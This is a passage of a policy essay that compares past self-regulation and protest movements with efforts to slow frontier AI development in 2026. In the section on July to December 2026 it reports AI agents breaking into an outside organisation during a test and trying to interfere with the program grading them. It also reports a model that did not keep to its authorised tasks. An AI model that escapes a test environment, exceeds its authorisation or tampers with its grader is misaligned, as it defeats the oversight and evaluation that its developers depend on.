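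For now, scientists lose very little by not making mirror organisms. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees with his verdict in the title. No company sells mirror organisms, and the researchers who gave them up can still study mirror molecules. Making a mirror organism would take years of expensive work, much of which would probably need public money. The norm is easy to maintain now because almost nobody could break it, but Internazionale's *Meglio non passare attraverso lo specchio* (2026) warns that progress in synthetic biology, helped by AI, may change that sooner than the 2024 warning assumed.

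A simple calculation shows why this matters. If *n* laboratories are able to break a norm, and each has an independent chance *q* of doing so over some period, then

chance that nobody breaks it = (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose *q* is 0.5 per cent. The chance that nobody breaks the norm is then 90 per cent with 20 laboratories, 37 per cent with 200, and less than 1 per cent with 1,000. Laboratories are not independent, because they watch one another, and a prison sentence for one scientist lowers *q* for the rest, as seems to have happened after 2018. The rules could still be strengthened after three edited children were born, but if the warning about mirror life is right, strengthening them after the first breach might be too late.

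### An Asilomar for AI

AI researchers have repeatedly invoked the 1975 meeting, sometimes by holding their own meetings at Asilomar. In 2009 a panel of the main American association for AI research met there to discuss the field's long-term future. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, held a larger conference there with academics and people from the leading companies. It produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants who voted on it. One is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race. Another is that superintelligence should serve all of humanity rather than one state or organisation. More than a thousand AI researchers signed the principles.

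The two meetings have little in common besides their location. The biologists had named particular experiments and stopped doing them before they met, and a funder enforced their conclusions. The 2017 principles didn't require anyone to stop a particular experiment, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. In March 2023 the same institute asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, about as long as the 1974 pause, but no leading company did so.

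Some critics do not want AI researchers to copy even the original 1975 Asilomar conference. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in 2015, during the debate about editing human embryos, that Asilomar let scientists define what was at stake and reduce it to technical risks they could manage themselves. The complaint applies at least as well to AI, where many of the people drafting principles also stand to profit from the technology. But inviting a wider range of people in 1975 would have made agreement harder to reach, and probably slower.

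A more practical objection is that AI research lacks the conditions that helped the biologists. Much frontier AI research happens at companies that keep their methods secret, so publication no longer exposes a breach. These companies already compete for customers, whereas in 1975 the first recombinant drug was years away. Professional standing still has some influence, since companies compete for a small number of experts, who can refuse to work on a project or resign in public. Governments could also imitate the NIH by attaching safety conditions to contracts and research grants, but the leading AI companies get most of their money from private investors and need government funding far less than Berg's colleagues did.

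## Self-regulation by industry: nuclear operators, chemical makers and AI companies

Companies have also tried to regulate themselves, usually after an accident at one of them damaged the whole industry's reputation. Suleyman's hope for a more cautious culture in technology companies depends on such efforts working. American nuclear power operators created their own inspectorate in 1979 and are widely thought to have made their plants safer. American chemical makers adopted a code of conduct in 1989, but researchers found no sign that it made its members pollute less.

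### Inspectors from the plant next door

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but it made the public suspicious of every American reactor, even the well-run ones. By the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, the operators accepted the inspections because they recognised that each company's actions affected all the others. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after the same idea.

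Every couple of years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant. It watches the operators at work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and gives the plant a score from 1 (the best) to 4. INPO keeps the scores from the public, but the heads of the other companies learn who is doing badly. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to this private criticism and to the involvement of every chief executive, more than to fines or public embarrassment.

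Nuclear operators also have financial reasons to regulate one another. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at another plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that this made the plants one another's insurers and is why they founded INPO. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. The difficulty of getting insurance seems more important than the shared liability, because in 1979 the law required a contribution of only $5 million per reactor, far less than the cost of a forced shutdown. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, and it is now more than $150 million. The plants' mutual insurer also considers INPO's scores when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection raises a plant's costs even if it has no accident.

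INPO also has a regulator behind it. It twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown after doing its own inspection. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Others thought it was rather lenient. POGO, a watchdog group in Washington, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that his agency had given way to industry and asked who was regulating whom. But an operator that ignored INPO could not be sure that the NRC would give way again.

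A year after the accident, American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time. By 2010 the figure was above 90 per cent, and the country had not had another comparable accident. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979 and better companies bought many of the worst plants. Operators also had a financial reason to follow good advice, since a reactor earns more when it runs more. Because every operator joined INPO, researchers can't compare members with non-members.

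That may change. Camacho reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several new companies planning to build reactors are reluctant to join. If they stayed out, they would benefit from the industry's good reputation without paying for the inspections that help maintain it.

### A code without penalties

The chemical industry had its own disaster in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main trade association made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to have a programme for reducing waste, for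 example, but let each company decide how much to reduce. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members became cleaner than other chemical companies. This was possible because American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. The study covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

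A pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so the study weighted each release by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report:

weighted emissions = sum of (pounds released ÷ pounds that trigger a report)

The trigger is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so arsenic counted 5,000 times as much per pound. King and Lenox then estimated the normal emissions for a facility of each one's size and branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

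Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some of the models they improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, because that difference was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for lasting differences between companies. This test relies mainly on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Companies that polluted heavily for their size and type were also more likely to be members.

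Weighted emissions across the whole industry nevertheless fell by nearly half. The rate of improvement rose after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Neither possibility gives much support to the idea that the programme made its own members cleaner.

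Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, groups the problems of self-regulation under three economic terms: adverse selection, where poor performers join to hide among good ones; moral hazard, where members put in less effort than they promised because nobody checks; and free riding, where outsiders enjoy the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. INPO dealt with the first two through inspections and with the third by making membership almost unavoidable. Its task was also easier because it had few members, most of which sold electricity in regulated markets where they hardly competed.

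King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can find out what a company is doing and impose a penalty. The chemical industry later took some of this advice by adding outside verification and a system for disciplining companies, according to Andrew King in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*. He says his more recent research found signs of improvement.

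### If a model can do this, we will do that

AI companies began with something closer to Responsible Care. In July 2023 seven of them, including Inflection AI, which Suleyman then ran, made eight promises at the White House, including to test models before release and to protect them from theft. By the following summer 16 companies had signed. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 on their disclosures about keeping these promises. The average was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so the scores measure openness more than safety. Openness still matters, because outsiders have little reason to rely on a promise they can't check, even if the company keeps it.

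The more specific promises are in documents called safety frameworks. In a framework, a company lists dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and what the company will do if the model acquires them. One ability might be giving real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. The company tests its models for this during training and before release. If the tests can't rule it out, the company must have safeguards in place before it goes further, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft. More capable models cross further thresholds and need stronger safeguards. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, this way. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks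 within nine months.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Most of the leading companies then published one, although some did so late. (American and European laws have since made parts of this compulsory.)

A good framework makes a company decide what would count as too dangerous before it has a finished product to sell. But the company writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can change the framework. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead.

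A reasonable argument for the change is that if only the careful company stops, the careless ones set the pace of development. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition may seldom hold. The change also shows how little a voluntary promise binds a company once keeping it seems to put the company at a disadvantage. The chemical makers' code at least belonged to an association, so no single member could rewrite it.

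### July to December 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they also tried to interfere with the program grading their test. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls the incident the first verifiable case of a major AI company losing control of its model during a test. Anthropic's breaches of three other organisations happened during misconfigured tests.

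OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic halted outside hacking tests and suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks. Employees of AI companies also published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which gave the idea its name.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He said he did not want to halt training. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the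 dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public. Withholding abilities is a much smaller concession than slowing research, because an AI system can escape during a test, before any public release.

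In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditing. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI #188* that the accord let the companies meet to agree on safety standards and asked them to bring in embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

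On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, warned in an essay that superintelligence was close and that choices over the next year would shape humanity's future. He argued that the industry would probably have to leave its "default path" but did not say whether Meta was on it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*. Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) adds that he proposed no specific changes. When readers pointed out that he was taking part in the AI race, Wang replied that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg had asked all AI companies to use most of their computing power for customers rather than for AI that improves itself (ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) carries the text). That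 request suits Meta, which sells advertising, but such a shared limit might be useful if outsiders could check it.

Amodei went further than Wang on 30 November. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if its security and safety work was not good enough by then. It had also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

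### Do the new evaluators resemble INPO?

Embedded evaluators come closer to the "informed outsiders" that King and Lenox recommended than anything AI companies had accepted before. Amodei cites as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. An evaluator working inside an AI company can see how it trains its models as well as test the finished product. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

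Evaluators had started work at Anthropic by the end of November. OpenAI had also announced an arrangement, though Zvi's *AI #195* calls its evaluators only "somewhat embedded".

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Shared, for how to run a plant | Shared, but each company set its own targets | Mostly each company's own framework |
| Who checks | Teams with staff from other plants | The company itself | The company, with outside evaluators at some |
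| Cost of a breach | Shame before peers, dearer insurance, possible shutdown by the regulator | Expulsion, which never happened | Bad publicity, and legal penalties for some breaches |
| Who can stay out | In practice, no existing operator | Any company willing to leave the association | Any company |

The evaluators can tell the public or a regulator what they find, if their contract allows it, but they can't fine the company or stop a training run. The company can also end the arrangement, because it is voluntary. By contrast, bank supervisors have legal powers, and INPO can take problems to the NRC. The evaluators' access would be much more useful if a law required it and gave somebody the power to act on their reports. Amodei now asks for such a law.

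AI companies also lack the nuclear industry's strongest financial tie, since none has to pay for another's accident. Amodei urged every leading company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, but OpenAI's rivals could just as well have seen it as a chance to win customers. A compulsory insurance pool would give them a reason to care about one another's safety. Inspections by competitors would be harder to arrange than in the nuclear industry, because visiting engineers could carry away ideas worth billions. Zvi's *AI #189* mentions a prize of $5–20 million for helping AI companies inspect each other.

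### Culture, scandal or share price?

Cynics read Amodei's first essay as marketing, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and a warning that its products might be too powerful also advertises them. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists reactions that ranged from calling the essay marketing to calling it far too little, far too late. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that xAI was also raising billions for more computing power while its head endorsed a slower pace.

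The advertising theory explains the essay better than it explains the delay. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei said in a speech that day that the company would adjust its training and releases to what was safe, and he announced the delay 11 days later. A company trying to raise its share price would not usually tell new shareholders that its next product will be late. In June, before the incidents, Anthropic had also asked for binding tests and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported.

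Other evidence is less favorable. In October somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and Zvi, in *AI #191*, judged it weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees the same month. The dismissals are weak evidence on their own, because their significance depends on the reasons for them, but they hardly suggest that the company has become more tolerant of internal critics. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after shelving version 6.1. If it fixed the problem in that time, the process worked as it should, but the company was still delayed by only a few weeks.

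Fear of lawsuits probably played a part too. Holland & Knight lists private litigation and directors' duties to shareholders among the risks AI companies must manage. A company whose leaders have publicly described a danger will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. Lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend caution, but also to advise leaders against discussing dangers publicly.

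Amodei calls his theory of how culture changes a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Similar pressure kept biologists to their pause in 1974, when laboratories depended on the good opinion of a small community. It may well work for practices that require little sacrifice. But Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and so speeds up the race it wants to make safer. He also doubts that even the best company's practices are good enough.

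The motive may matter less than these arguments assume. Fear and self-interest drove both the nuclear operators in 1979 and the chemical companies after Bhopal, but the operators created inspections that continued after the public lost interest, while the chemical companies mostly wrote a code. Most of the 2026 measures depend on a few executives who could reverse them next year. The exception is the embedded evaluators, who might become a permanent institution if the AI companies keep them after a bad report or a profitable quarter.

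### What it costs to slow down alone

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial". For a company with a three-month lead, six weeks is half of it. Google meanwhile released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company that waits alone therefore risks losing customers to one that doesn't. The safety it gains is also worth less than what it gives up, because the danger depends on what everyone builds.

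Anthropic also adopted a rule aimed at AI self-improvement. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it keeps the model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists this among his five proposals, along with risk assessments, safety tests, embedded evaluators and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further.

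Suppose each model helps to build the next one, and building takes *b* days after a wait of *w* days. Then

generations per year = 365 ÷ (*b* + *w*)

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 3.8 |

At a pace of one model every four months, Anthropic's own rule makes almost no difference. If AI shortened the work to a week, a 14-day wait would still allow 17 generations a year, while a 90-day wait would allow fewer than four. The longer wait would therefore put a real limit on the pace of development, and it would matter most in the situation that Amodei fears. But a company could weaken its effect by making each generation a bigger step, by continuing to build with the previous model while it waited, or by arguing that a new model doesn't advance the frontier.

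Any shared limit also needs a measure that rivals accept. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that others do the same. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, with lower scores being better. A model that gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance each time has a perplexity of 8. An agreement could limit how fast perplexity falls, but companies would all have to use the same secret test text. The measure also covers only the first stage of training, so a company could stay within the limit and still make a model much more dangerous through later training, where AI agents get many of their skills.

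### The law against agreeing to slow down

Even if every leading company wanted to slow down together, American law might stop them. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement to slow down could count as limiting output or innovation. Safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In a similar European case, the EU fined carmakers €875 million in 2021 for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required (Loupia, *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, 2026).

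By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, there was a lawsuit that subscribers could join. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports its claim that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown at the expense of paying customers. Publicly agreeing with a rival's essay isn't normally illegal, and a company can legally decide alone to delay a model, as Anthropic did. But the suit gives executives a reason to avoid the conversations that a joint slowdown would need.

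Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so the companies could discuss joint limits, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Antitrust officials were unenthusiastic. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, officials in the previous administration, also thought existing law was sufficient, and Kanter said it does not prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

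The officials are probably right about most safety work. In 2014 the government reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, and the same reasoning should cover warnings about a model that deceives its testers. It is much less clear that this reasoning covers an agreement about when to train or release a model, which is what Amodei requested. Companies also lack general guidance. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* notes that the government withdrew its guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. In mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included debate over whether a safety slowdown needs special protection.

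The quickest remedy is for companies to ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The head of its antitrust division has offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. But a favourable answer would describe only the department's intentions, and customers could still sue. The White House Accord has the same weakness, because a president's approval does not amend the Sherman Act. Congress could write a narrow exemption, perhaps by extending an existing law that reduces the damages companies face over joint research. The exemption could require a government official to attend the meetings and forbid companies to discuss prices or customers.

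A speed limit set by law would avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with their rivals. It would also bind companies that prefer not to slow down. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that the largest companies would write the rules and use them to keep others out, and that Amodei says nothing about who would control the regulator. The leaked draft bill makes the worry about large companies writing the rules harder to dismiss. An American limit would also not bind Chinese developers. By Amodei's estimate they are rarely more than six to 12 months behind, so if each 90-day wait shortened the American lead by 90 days, the lead would be gone after two to four generations of models.

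## Public movements: nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops and AI

Executives and legislators rarely slow down a profitable technology unless voters, customers or employees pressure them to. Suleyman wants a mass public movement to apply that pressure, which movements can do in several ways.

Public movements can win elections or frighten politicians who might lose them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel faced a threat from the Greens in state elections and turned against nuclear power, according to *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023). Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023, despite an energy crisis. Customers can also refuse to buy a product, residents can persuade a council to refuse a building permit, and opponents can sue. Authors who accused Anthropic of copying pirated books won a $1.5 billion settlement in 2025, although the judge had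 already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal.

Finally, a movement can stigmatise a technology so that people don't want to work on it. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. But stigma can fade. In 2025 the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

### The nuclear freeze

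In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg published a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Peace groups had been asking the United States to stop on its own, but Forsberg thought most Americans would support a halt that bound both countries. The first votes suggested she was right. That November the proposal won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it, including many that also voted for Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear build-up.

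The nuclear freeze campaign grew quickly. In June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. Campaigners collected 2.3 million signatures. Voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it, and these referendums covered about a third of the electorate. In 1983 polls, an average of 72 per cent supported the freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

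None of these votes bound the president. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate defeated a similar one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won 49 states. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a freeze. However, Congress delayed funding for the new MX missile in December 1982. In *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major American weapons programme. The United States eventually deployed 50 of the missiles instead of the 100 Reagan wanted.

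Historians disagree about how much the nuclear freeze movement influenced the arms treaties that followed. Wittner argues in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the movement constrained Reagan. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Other historians, including Paul Lettow, credit Reagan's own hatred of these weapons. The 1983 remark fits both accounts, since Reagan was worried about the politics but considered a far more radical response than they required.

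White House documents support part of Wittner's case. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes a 1982 memo in which the national security adviser said the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". Another official advised borrowing the campaign's language to co-opt its supporters. In Maar's view, Reagan's 1983 plan for a missile shield then took away the movement's momentum. The memos show that the White House feared the movement. They are weaker evidence that this fear produced treaties, because officials can often defuse a campaign with better speeches.

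The timing also suggests that the movement did not have a large effect on the treaties. Press coverage fell sharply after 1983, and the movement was fading well before Washington and Moscow agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in 1987. Reagan pursued arms control harder after his re-election, which suggests that he was not acting mainly out of fear of the voters. Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 explains the timing better. Wittner replies that Gorbachev took many of his ideas from Western peace campaigners, whom he often met. Gorbachev said so himself, though he also had good reasons to flatter them. The movement probably changed what Reagan said and made him more willing to negotiate, but it had much less effect on what the treaties contained.

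### Crops that Europe refused

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops stopped more than the freeze did, though only in Europe. Activists had questioned the crops since the 1980s without attracting much attention. In March 1996, the first shipments of GM crops arrived during Britain's panic over mad cow disease, and a year later scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Neither was related to GM food, but press coverage of the crops became much more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain, according to Harrison's longer study of the campaign, *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*.

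Campaigners pressured shops as well as governments. Iceland, a British supermarket chain, dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other major chains had done the same by the spring of 1999. Activists also destroyed trial crops, which made research more expensive, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Several countries had already banned EU-approved crops. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals, and the EU approved no new GM crop between 1998 and 2004.

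The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about the EU's handling of genetically modified crops. In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had unduly delayed approvals and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. By then the EU had resumed approvals, but this made little difference to what farmers planted. Supermarkets could still refuse to stock the products, even though trade law could make officials process applications. In 2015 the EU let each member state ban cultivation, and more than half of them did so.

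The campaign against GM crops kept them out of nearly all of Europe's fields and off most of its supermarket shelves but did not stop their spread elsewhere. By 2018 European farmers were growing GM crops on roughly 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The worldwide area had grown from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million. Europe also imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, and shops do not have to label meat from animals that ate it.

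The European campaign against GM food benefited from some unusually favourable conditions. Shoppers gave up almost nothing by avoiding GM food, because it was at best slightly cheaper. Green parties were in several governments, and a few determined countries could hold up a decision for the whole EU. The campaign succeeded even though scientific reviews have found no evidence that the approved crops are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones, so a movement's success is poor evidence that its fears were justified.

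### What the protests imply for AI

Harrison wrote both studies in 2023 during a research fellowship on catastrophic risks. He argues that Suleyman compares AI with the wrong technologies. Individual tinkerers developed electricity and the printing press, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between great powers. Harrison therefore looks at technologies with similar commercial or strategic forces behind them, and estimates how much protest mattered in each case:

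influence = chance of the outcome with protests − chance without them

| Outcome | Harrison's estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Britain's tighter emissions targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
| Reagan's turn towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs | 5–25 |
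| Nuclear treaties after the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Stricter ozone limits from 1990 | 1–10 |

These numbers are educated guesses. Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases, and he discloses that he has taken part in AI protests. He also looked for cases in which protest might have worked, so we can't use the list to estimate how often protest fails. Most of these technologies gave ordinary people little they would miss. Fossil fuels are the obvious exception, and protests against them mostly brought forward the dates of official targets. Still, the cases refute the idea that movements always fail against technologies with commercial or military value.

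In 2023 Harrison thought protests were unlikely to bring about an American pause on AI soon, mainly because campaigners had no political allies. He also noted that no shocking event had yet mobilised the public. Both conditions had changed by late 2026, after the breach at Hugging Face and an election in which dozens of candidates ran against the AI industry. However, Harrison had been optimistic partly because he thought AI companies were lobbying less than the biotechnology industry had in the 1990s, and that would be hard to argue now.

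Harrison doubted that boycotts would work, partly because developers were already losing money and did not depend on near-term sales. That argument is weaker today. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's midterm drubbing demonstrates power of data-center opponents* (2026), and a company with shareholders would notice if customers left. His other reason, that AI is part of so many products that it would be hard to avoid, still holds. In 1998, by contrast, a shopper could avoid genetically modified tomatoes by choosing a different tin.

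### Letters, marches and a bill

The AI movement began with experts and open letters. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause collected more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause followed. In October 2025 the institute published a more demanding statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Writing in Persuasion, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI lists among the signatories Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

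The institute followed this in 2026 with a Pro-Human AI Declaration and a Pro-Human Assembly. In *Statement*, the institute's head, Aguirre (2026), asked every country to require a licence before a company develops or releases an AI system, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and stop work on AI that improves itself. ControlAI concentrates on legislators, and Miotti counts more than 150 in Britain and Canada who have warned of extinction and called for binding limits.

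Street protests against AI have been small. PauseAI, founded in 2023 to campaign for a pause in frontier development, joined a group called Pull the Plug for a march and citizens' assembly in London in early 2026. About 300 people attended at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The European GM campaign also relied on small, theatrical protests, so low turnout does not necessarily mean the campaign will fail. But protests this small would not frighten a government the way a million people in New York did.

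Some members of Congress now share the campaigners' aims, including Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, whose bill would ban the release of superintelligence. Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the November results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). The new Democratic majority could at least give the bill a hearing. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats have, and Trump could still veto it.

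### The neighbours of the data centres

Opposition to data centres has become much larger than the campaign against superintelligence. More than 500 American jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the November elections, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). Voters then approved restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballots, by the most widely reported count. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. In Ohio, 11 municipalities passed outright bans.

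Democrats who had promised to pause or restrict data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Texas was the biggest surprise. Governor Greg Abbott had once wanted the state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in September he ordered officials to stop issuing data centre permits. A campaign group found that the state was still issuing some. Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the order an "election year pause" and won by 57 per cent to 41, according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). Reagan's aides had been more successful when they borrowed the language of the nuclear freeze movement.

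Most of these voters were not trying to prevent superintelligence. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its makers. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an organiser in El Paso said that rural Texans resented politicians who closed schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

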